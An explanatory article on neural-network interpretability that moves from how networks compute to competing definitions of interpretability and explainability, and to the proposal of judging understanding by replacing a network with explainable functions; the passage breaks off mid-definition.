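# Explainability and interpretability of neural networks, and the test of replacing a network with explainable functions

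## What is inside a trained neural network, and why is seeing it not enough?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes in numbers, which may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Engineers write the program that does the fitting but not the function it produces, and for large networks nobody can yet explain in full how that function gets from input to output. Research on this problem is usually called interpretability or explainability, although researchers disagree about what the two words mean. Under one proposed test, people understand a network when they can replace it with a smaller set of functions that they can explain and that performs as well. The meaning of "replace" and "performs as well" depends on what a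 network consists of and how researchers measure it.

### Units, layers and training

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with one more number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. For example, a unit with inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1 computes the sum 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so its output is 0.5. If the second input is 4 instead, the sum is −1.5 and the output is 0. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. Units side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without a nonlinear f, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than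 a single layer of weighted sums.

Weights and biases together are the network's parameters. They usually start out as random numbers. Training then adjusts them to lower a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples. For each parameter w, the computer works out how much the loss L would rise if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

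w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step over many examples. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and a new input changes only the network's activations.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the opening "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Training needs no human to mark the answers, because the right answer is whatever token came next in the text.

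Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each with two main parts. The attention heads move information between tokens. For example, the verb that follows "The secretaries near the cars" has to agree with "secretaries". The model predicts that verb from the position of "cars", and an attention head can carry information about "secretaries" to that position. The feedforward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and consists of units much like the one above. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of MLP neurons in the model Llama 3.1 8B that map a city to its state, a step towards naming the state's capital. The attention heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running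 total called the residual stream. The model uses the final total to compute a score for every token it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Researchers measure the result in several ways. Accuracy is how often a model gives the correct answer, so a model that correctly labels 90 out of 100 film reviews as favourable or unfavourable has an accuracy of 90%. For language models the more common measure is cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the token that came next. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose a model reads "so long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model's overall loss is the average over a long text.

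The loss uses a logarithm for a practical reason. A good model makes the whole training text probable, and its probability is a product of very many numbers below one. As Heintz (2026) explains in a lecture at Linköping University, taking logarithms converts the product to a sum, and adding a minus sign turns the search for the highest probability into a search for the lowest loss.

Perplexity is the same quantity on a more intuitive scale, e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. For example, Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a program from February 2026, trains a miniature transformer on 32,000 names and runs it to predict names letter by letter from a vocabulary of 27 tokens. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's post, the loss starts near 3.3,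 the same as for blind guessing among 27 tokens (ln 27 ≈ 3.30, a perplexity of 27). After 1,000 training steps it is about 2.37, a perplexity of roughly 11. Lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model, because perplexity tracks performance on practical tasks in some settings but not in others, according to Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model*.

All of these measures describe the network from outside. To find out which inner parts matter, researchers use ablation, which means removing a component, or fixing its output at zero or at its average, and seeing what changes. Setting activations to zero is simpler, but it can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so many experiments use the average. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised feedforward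 blocks ("experts") of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by 2.9%. Loss is a logarithm, so a small percentage rise in it can understate the effect. If a model's loss went from 2.00 to 2.06, a rise of 3%, its perplexity would go from 7.4 to 7.8, a rise of 6%.

Ablation can also isolate the parts behind one behaviour. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and compared its scores for the right and wrong form of the verb, "are" and "is". They let about 200 MLP neurons run normally and fixed the others at their averages. The model still preferred the right form almost as strongly as when it was intact. Results like this locate a behaviour in the network but don't explain what the neurons involved compute together.

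### A complete description that explains nothing

Researchers can inspect every weight in a trained neural network and compute any activation for any input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from this fact in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* The code that builds and trains a network to recognise images or play Go fills a few computer screens, and students learn to understand it in an ordinary course. Together, the code and the weights describe the network completely. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody, themselves included, who feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, or why it picks one Go move over another.

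Since 2019, the code has stayed short while the number of weights has grown. Karpathy's microgpt is 200 lines long and, by his account, contains the full algorithm behind a GPT, the family of transformers that includes ChatGPT; "everything else is just efficiency". Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and a person who read one every second would need about 12,800 years to finish. Length is only part of the problem, because the same reader could get through the 4,192 parameters of the trained microgpt in seventy minutes and still have only a list of numbers.

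For a satisfying description of a network, Lillicrap and Kording imagine an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training. They had no such language to offer, and they suspect that networks for complicated tasks may not compress into anything short enough for people to grasp. They advise settling, at least for now, for understanding how networks learn, which means understanding the architecture, the loss and the learning rule. This is sound advice for engineers, who change those things to build better networks, but it does little for someone with a question about one particular network. Training microgpt on place names instead of people's names produces a different network from the same 200 lines of code, so the code alone cannot show how either network works.

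No one can try every input and record what happens, either. Microgpt reads up to 16 tokens at a time, each one of 27 possible tokens, so there are about 8 × 10²² different inputs of full length. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that programmers face the same difficulty with ordinary software and get round it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all its inputs. He compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer produces by translating the programmer's text, and its activations to the program's variables. A reader can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, understanding a weight requires knowing what the activations at its two ends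 represent.

Olah is more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording, because people do eventually come to understand very large compiled programs, even operating systems. He expects neural networks to be at least as hard to understand, and he thinks researchers can succeed only if they can split the activations into pieces that they can understand separately.

Many single neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an early image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several neurons. These patterns overlap, so one neuron can respond to several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,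 2022) worked out this explanation in very small networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) connects superposition with features that are rare in the training data. Rare features seldom occur together, so the overlap does little harm to the network's predictions.

In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how common the problem is. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, though he grants that the figure depends on what counts as a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates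 them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Labeling every neuron in plain English would not explain how the neurons work together to produce a single word, and a large model needs a great many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the increase in its loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

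### Why people want more than the weights

Good test results are enough for many uses of a neural network, but they are a poor guide to how it will handle inputs that nobody tested. In *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a lecture at Boston University, Mueller (2026) gives the example of a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It gets "The movie was great" and "I hated it" right, but it only looks for keywords. "Great" means positive, "hate" means negative, and a review with none of the listed words counts as positive. Anyone who can see these rules can tell, without running the program, that it will label "not great at all" as positive. Nobody can make a similar prediction by reading the weights of a large network.

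The same gap makes safety hard to check. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explains that the arithmetic of each neuron is simple and fully known, but how it leads to the model's behaviour is not, which makes it hard to diagnose failures or certify a model as safe. Good results on a test can also mislead. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, for instance about cyberattacks, and then check that it does badly on questions about the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the neurons of models treated in this way and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

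Other reasons for explanation concern the people who use a model or are affected by its decisions. *Interpreting NLP Models* (2025), a university lecture, lists several motives, including flagging decisions made for poor reasons, helping people decide when to take a model's advice, and meeting ethical duties to those a decision affects. An applicant refused a bank loan wants to know what counted against the application and whether it should have, and a list of weights is little help with either.

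Krishna and Kamath (2026), in *Interpretability*, a lecture at the University of Washington, distinguish three things that someone may find by looking inside a model. If the model relies on the wrong thing, engineers can build a better one, and if it relies on the right thing, people have grounds to trust it. It may also rely on something that nobody knew about, in which case researchers can learn something new from it.

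## What do interpretability and explainability mean?

Suppose the bank that refused the loan relies on a neural network. The network takes in thirty facts about each applicant, such as income, debts and late payments, and outputs the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank requires a probability of at least 0.70, so it refuses an applicant who gets 0.58. Researchers could agree on every fact about this network and still disagree about whether anyone can interpret it or explain the refusal, because they mean different things by "interpret" and "explain".

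Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. He concluded that it had no formal technical meaning and stood for several separate ideas. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by specialists, reports that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept "ill-defined".

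Many of the definitions conflate three questions: who has to understand the model, whether they have to understand all of it or only one of its decisions, and whether its builders designed it so that people could follow it or someone explained it after training.

### Who has to understand

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". An explanation can therefore succeed with one person and fail with another. A loan applicant may be satisfied with "Your debts are too high for your income", while a regulator who suspects discrimination needs far more. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect people's needs to vary with their expertise and the time they have, which may be very short at a hospital bedside and days in a research project. They also think that some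 systems, such as a machine that sorts mail by postal code, need no explanation, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Loans are harder, because a bank can train a network to predict repayment but cannot fully define a fair decision.

Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) tightened this definition in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*. They argue that an explanation should ideally consist of if-then rules, or something people can turn into such rules, expressed in terms that come from knowledge of the task. The rule "If debts exceed half of income and two payments were late, refuse" would qualify because a loan officer already thinks in those terms, whereas a rule about the activation of neuron 212 would not. Zhang and colleagues use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, as does the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence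 (XAI)* (2025).

Zhang and colleagues' definition of interpretability sets no limit on length. The source code of the Linux operating system counts as interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer, and so does a very deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer). If someone rewrote the bank's network as ten thousand rules about income and debts, the result would also count as interpretable, though the applicant might disagree.

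In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) rate explanations on two scales, interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses terms that are meaningful to that person. It is more complete if it lets people anticipate what the system will do in more situations. If a system rejects a loan application, "Your debts are too high" is an interpretable explanation but not a very complete one, since it leaves open whether halving the debts would have changed the decision. A printout of every weight and operation is perfectly complete, but hardly anyone could understand it.

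Gilpin and colleagues call a model "explainable" only if, besides describing itself simply, it can defend its actions, give relevant answers to questions and withstand an audit. In their usage, every explainable model is interpretable, but not the reverse. They also warn against judging explanations only by asking people, who tend to prefer simple ones. A bank that picked the explanation its customers liked best could end up with one that persuades them but hides what the network does.

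A definition by Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), quoted by the software-quality site arc42, explicitly makes explainability depend on the audience. A system is explainable only with respect to some aspect of it, to some addressee and in some context, and only if something or someone, not necessarily the system itself, can give that addressee information that leads to understanding. Here the aspect might be the refusal, the addressee the applicant, the context an appeal and the explainer a bank employee. The same network may not be explainable if the addressee is the regulator instead.

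### How much a person can follow

Lipton proposed replacing the word "interpretability" with several narrower terms. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations that people produce after training, and he divides transparency into three kinds.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model for the loan multiplies each of the thirty facts by a weight and adds up the results. At ten seconds per multiplication, a clerk could do the multiplications for one applicant in five minutes. A small network with the same thirty inputs, two layers of a hundred units each and one output has 13,100 weights, so the same clerk would need more than 36 hours. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human limits keep the range of plausible answers fairly narrow.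 Many researchers would resist his conclusion that no family of models is interpretable by nature. He reaches it because a linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough list of rules, is harder to simulate than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. In a linear credit-scoring model, for example, the weight on late payments seems to show how strongly they count against an applicant. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses roughly this kind of model and, Lipton reports, gives interpretability as a reason. But such weights can mislead when read alone. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

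Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for deep networks. If the bank trained its network twice from different random starting weights, it could get two networks that give different results for this applicant. Even knowing how training works, the bank could not predict which network a given run would produce.

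A model can have one of the three kinds of transparency without having another. Anyone can work out the output of a single unit by hand, so the unit is simulatable, but it is not decomposable if nobody knows what its inputs stand for. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nevertheless treats the three as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* adopts Lipton's three terms but applies algorithmic transparency to the finished model instead of to training. It calls a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny. By that definition, any network with published weights would seem to be algorithmically transparent, including the deep networks that Lipton used as his example of models that are not.

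### The whole model or one decision

Simulating a whole model can be much harder than simulating one of its decisions. Suppose the bank used a decision tree that asks every applicant twenty yes-or-no questions, choosing each question according to the previous answers. The applicant can follow the twenty steps that led to the refusal, but the whole tree may have 2²⁰ endpoints, or about a million, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton makes the same distinction and suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

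Doshi-Velez and Kim define global interpretability as knowing a model's general patterns, and local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. Someone looking for bias needs global interpretability, since a single rejection rarely shows how the network treats a whole group. Zhang and colleagues add semi-local explanations, which cover a group of similar inputs, such as all applicants under twenty-five.

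*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) calls one explanation local relative to another if the outcomes it accounts for are a subset of those the other accounts for. The paper's example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, h(x) = |x|. For positive inputs, a simpler function, f(x) = x, explains every output correctly. Given −3, though, the network outputs 3 and the simpler function gives −3. Unless someone states the restriction x > 0, nothing in the local explanation shows where it stops being true.

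Local explanations of real networks rarely have such a clear boundary. A common method for images produces a map of the pixels that would most change the output if altered, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. In the loan case, a local explanation might be that paying off €2,000 of the applicant's debt would raise the probability from 0.58 to 0.71. This is useful to that applicant but may be false for the next one, whose problem is late payments.

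Gilpin and colleagues draw a further, independent distinction between explaining why a particular input led to a particular output and explaining what information the network contains. If we find that a group of units tracks the ratio of debts to income, we learn something about the information in the network, but we haven't explained any particular refusal.

### Built in or added afterwards

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes models that are built to be interpretable from models that are explained afterwards. The builders of an interpretable model restrict its form in advance, so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. For example, the bank could require that an extra late payment never raise an applicant's score. Rudin writes that an explanation, in the most common use of the word,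 is a separate model that imitates most of what a black box does. In her example, the black box predicts that people behind on current credit are more likely to default on a new loan.

In Rudin's terms, the bank's network is not interpretable, and no explanation published afterwards can make it so. She opposes relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions. She also argues that interpretability can have no universal definition, because the right restriction depends on the field. Using few variables often helps people with tables of data, since they can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but it may not help in other fields.

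Lipton uses "interpretability" more broadly than Rudin, to include explanations made after training, which he calls post-hoc. He observes that this is the only kind of interpretability people have. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal although nobody can inspect the officer's brain, and the process that produced those reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. So the same imitation of the bank's network is a post-hoc interpretation for Lipton, while Rudin sees it as what people resort to when they have no interpretable model.

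*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) defines an explainable model as one that can provide explanations without extra computation. By this definition, small decision trees are explainable and deep networks are not, so "explainable" covers much the same models that Rudin calls interpretable. A bank that bought software to explain its network could call the network explainable in the usage Rudin describes, but not under this definition.

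Other researchers avoid the conflict by leaving timing out of the definitions. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) divides both properties into an intrinsic form, which comes from the model's design, and a post-hoc form, which comes from later analysis. It defines interpretability as understanding, at least approximately, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and explainability as connecting that understanding to existing knowledge in a scientific field. Finding that the bank's network tracks the ratio of debts to income would be an interpretation, and relating the ratio to what economists know about default would make it an explanation. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, already include terms from the field in their definition of interpretability.

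### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus and colleagues reject the common premise that neural networks lack explanations. They argue that networks satisfy four of the best-known accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science.

On the deductive-nomological account, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. The network's weights and structure can serve as the laws and the applicant's thirty facts as the particular facts, so the output of 0.58 follows by arithmetic. An inductive-statistical explanation shows that something was probable. For example, the training procedure and the data can explain how often the network is right. A causal-mechanical explanation traces the processes and interactions that led to the outcome, which here are the signals passing from unit to unit. On the "new mechanist" account, an explanation describes the parts, their activities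 and how they produce the result from start to finish. A description of the layers can provide this.

None of these accounts limits how complex an explanation can be. A deduction with 13,100 weights among its premises is still a deduction. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, because understanding depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues therefore hold that being able to explain something is necessary but not sufficient for understanding it.

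Interpretation, on this view, is something people do to an explanation. They start with one that is hard to understand and derive another that is easier. They may restrict it to fewer cases, as in the absolute-value example. They may put familiar terms in place of obscure ones, as when a doctor learns that the variable v in an explanation of a breast scan stands for white tissue in the image. Or they may approximate. If the network computes f(x), they look for a simpler function g(x) with similar outputs, and can measure the difference by adding up the squared gaps over all inputs:

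∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

A smaller number means that g approximates f more closely. In the loan example, one could start with the full arithmetic behind 0.58 and derive a short formula that gives nearly the same result for similar applicants.

This puts Erasmus and colleagues at odds with Lillicrap and Kording, for whom a complete description can leave a network unexplained. The two sides agree about the network but disagree about whether an explanation has to produce understanding in its audience, as some philosophers believe. Erasmus and colleagues concede that they have to count many bad explanations as explanations. Their position locates the difficulty more precisely, in making existing explanations easier to understand, but it brings the applicant no closer to an answer.

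### Explanations of the mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, and they want a narrower kind of explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by four properties that its explanations must have.

- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the network, not the larger system around it. It covers why the network output 0.58 and leaves out the bank's threshold of 0.70.
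- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than to fictions that happen to help with prediction.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
- **Falsifiable:** some observation could prove it wrong. If it holds that certain units track debt, then changing those units should change how the network treats debt.

Several ordinary explanations of the refusal do not meet these conditions. "Applicants with high debts are usually refused" describes a correlation, and "the network is there to protect the bank from losses" describes a purpose. Explanations that appeal only to general laws do not meet the conditions either, although Erasmus and colleagues accept them as good ones.

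Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness, which other researchers call fidelity, if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match as well. If an explanation predicts activations sᵢ at each layer i, and the network's real activations are xᵢ, its explanatory faithfulness depends on how close sᵢ stays to xᵢ at every layer for the inputs in question. A formula that reproduced every loan decision but computed nothing resembling the network's intermediate steps would have only behavioural faithfulness.

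The definition assumes that a network contains a structure people could understand if they found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and consider the project intractable without it. Lillicrap and Kording in effect question this principle when they doubt that complicated networks can be compressed.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) objects that researchers seldom specify the aim of interpreting a network, so it is unclear what counts as a valid explanation. It adds the requirement of compositionality, which means that people must be able to combine their understanding of the parts to explain the behaviour of the whole, and to trace that behaviour back to the parts. Lipton's decomposability is weaker because it requires only that each part make sense by itself.

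### What official bodies mean

Official definitions conflict too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In that framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose (NIST, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, 2023). NIST says transparency can answer what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the loan, explainability would cover how the network turned thirty facts into 0.58, and interpretability would cover what 0.58 means to the loan officer and why it led to a refusal. NIST is now revising the framework.

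*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a paper on rating the credibility of websites, nearly swaps NIST's definitions of the two words. It defines interpretability as how well a person can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the ability to justify a specific output after the fact. An engineer who asked the bank for "interpretability" could expect a diagram of the network under this definition, but a meaningful reason for the refusal under NIST's.

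The international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge the inconsistency. Their technical specification on the subject (ISO/IEC, 2025) uses "explainability" as the umbrella term and defines it as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, it refers to an audience, and it covers both models that people can follow by design and explanations added later. A proposed definition on the AI Standards Hub, a website about AI standards, instead makes interpretability the goal and explainability methods one way to reach it. It defines interpretability as how easily someone can understand a system's objective, its reasons and the effect of different inputs.

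European law gives people rights over automated decisions without settling what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, people can object to purely automated decisions that affect them significantly, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Article 86 of the Act entitles people harmed by a decision based on such scoring to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The explanation required by Article 86 is local, meaning that it covers a single decision, and a bank could produce it afterwards. In 2016, when the data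 protection rules were new, Lipton noted that it was unclear how anyone could prove that an explanation given under such a right was correct and not merely soothing.

The main contradictions are these:

| Point in dispute | One use | A conflicting use |
|---|---|---|
| Which word refers to a model's inner workings? | Interpretability (*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*) | Explainability (NIST) |
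| Is a deep network explainable? | Yes, already (Erasmus and colleagues) | No, because explaining it takes extra computation (*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*) |
| Can a later explanation make a model interpretable? | Yes, in the post-hoc sense (Lipton) | No, its builders have to design it that way (Rudin) |
| Can a model be explainable but not interpretable? | No (Gilpin and colleagues) | The words mean the same (Zhang and colleagues) |
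| Is a program too long to hold in mind interpretable? | Yes (Zhang and colleagues) | Not in the strictest sense (Lipton) |
| Which is the broader term? | Explainability (ISO/IEC) | Interpretability (proposal on the AI Standards Hub) |

### No agreed test of success

A vague definition can still be useful if it comes with a way to check whether someone has met it. Doshi-Velez and Kim went furthest towards providing one, because they thought the field relied too much on the idea that people know interpretability when they see it. They proposed three kinds of evaluation. The most demanding tests explanations in a real task. For example, loan officers might use them for a month while researchers count how many wrong refusals the officers catch. A less demanding kind gives ordinary people simplified tasks, such as predicting the network's output from an explanation and an application, or finding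 a change that would turn a refusal into an approval. The least demanding involves no people and uses a proxy such as the number of rules, ideally one that earlier experiments with people have validated.

All three produce numbers, but none defines what score is good enough. If loan officers predict the network's decisions correctly 85% of the time, that does not establish whether they understand it. The figure also depends on which officers took part and which applications they saw. Proxies are also hard to compare with one another. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to weigh a model that uses few variables against one that relies on few typical examples.

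Even simulatability has no standard measurement procedure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that one earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's output. The paper itself used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula. Both measures are sensible, but nobody can convert a score on one into a score on the other.

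*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) measures interpretability without using human judgments. It treats requests for explanation as queries to a model, such as which small change to an application would reverse the decision, and compares families of models by how much computation the answers require. The results support the common belief that tree-based and linear models are more interpretable than multilayer networks. But the ranking is of whole families, so a decision tree with a million endpoints belongs to a more interpretable family even though no one can understand it. The ranking also cannot show whether the bank understands the particular network it uses.

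Explanatory faithfulness comes closer, since it compares an explanation with a particular network, layer by layer, but it doesn't specify how closely the two must match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on what the explanation is for, and that even the choice of how to measure precision reflects someone's goals. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability by how much meaningful understanding an observer can derive from a model or an account of it, and states that its definitions are not measurement scales.

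So the bank can publish an explanation and claim to understand its network, and a critic can disagree, but none of these definitions specifies a result that would show which of them is wrong.

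## What is the proposal to judge understanding by replacement?

The bank and its critic could settle their dispute by experiment if they agreed that a person who understands a network can build something explainable that does the same job. The bank would write down functions that people can follow, replace the network with them, and check whether they predict repayment as well as the network did. AI safety researchers worked out this idea in forum posts and comments in 2018 and 2019.

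### From reverse compiling to a drop-in replacement

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published a post called *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of image-recognition networks. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed. By Hubinger's account, Olah pictured something like compilation in reverse, in which researchers would turn a trained network into code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. But it would be faithful to the network, whereas much other research only approximated what networks do in particular cases. Olah was optimistic because networks seemed to learn meaningful features, so people willing to inspect every neuron could eventually understand them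 all.

In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) explained that researchers have to create the code from nothing because training goes straight from a goal to the parameters and never produces source code. He expected the work to be very hard but not impossible.

Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), had described a similar goal in a post in June 2018 (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018). Filan later added that conversations with Olah had probably influenced the post. Filan wanted tools that turn a network into pseudocode, an informal program written for human readers. A line of it could use a high-level operation such as "sort" or "detect cats", but each operation would have its own pseudocode, and so on down to pieces of the network small enough to understand with pen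 and paper within an hour. Substituting all the pieces back in should produce the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter. In case they did matter, Filan thought developers should deploy the reconstructed network, because the pseudocode describes it exactly.

The word "faithful" left open how exact the match had to be. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, the programmer Wei Dai asked whether it meant producing identical outputs or only capturing the important elements. Dai doubted that identical outputs were possible, because networks are continuous and readable code is discrete. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team who did not claim to speak for him, replied that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Goh said that identical outputs are nearly impossible because computers round their arithmetic, so the team wanted "effectively identical" ones. Under Goh's working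 definition, an interpretable network is faithful if it can act as a "drop-in replacement" for the original with no effect on final accuracy. Researchers could round weights up or down and remove any that made no difference to accuracy. Goh answered Dai's point about continuity by noting that people already understand numerical algorithms.

Goh also wrote that the team was not interested in interpretable approximations of the network. Goh probably meant separate, simpler models that people accept even though they perform worse. A network with rounded or pruned weights is an approximation too, but it keeps the original network's computation and discards details that don't matter. Goh's two criteria are also distinct, since two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

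Dai suggested trying the idea on a toy network of 100 neurons. Goh answered that the team was already working on a fairly sophisticated vision model. Olah reported in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that in 2020 the team understood about 3,000 of that model's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. He challenged the field to fully understand a single network and asked how anyone would formalize that understanding.

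### How much can a person be expected to run?

Goh required the replacement to be interpretable but didn't say what would make it so. An obvious candidate is Lipton's simulatability, a person's ability to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. In a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett objected that no system that outperforms people could meet this standard, because a person who can carry out a system's whole procedure can perform as well as the system. His example was Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by simulating many possible continuations. Programmers know exactly how it works, but nobody could beat a strong version of it by doing the same calculations in their head.

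Barnett proposed "theory simulatability" instead. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours, then has to run it with only a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Monte Carlo tree search passes this test, but a large network fails because nobody can memorise its weights.

Several people raised problems in the comments. One was that a large decision tree also fails, since nobody can remember thousands of questions. Barnett agreed that only small trees are interpretable. Another was that the objection to Lipton does not always hold, because training could discover a rule that is simple enough for a person to apply and still beats every human expert. A third commenter thought the two cases really differ in how far an algorithm can be compressed. Barnett replied that the definition was never meant to be precise.

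Here it mainly limits the size of the replacement. Code that someone can learn in an afternoon is thousands of times shorter than the Linux kernel, so a replacement that satisfied Olah could fail Barnett's test completely.

### A definition from approximation theory

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Explain Neural Networks*, gave a definition with no human reader in it. They call a model explainable if we can know the global effect of each of its parameters on the output. Given a network f and a permitted error δ > 0, an explainable model E_f is an interpretation of f if

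|f(x) − E_f(x)| < δ for every input x.

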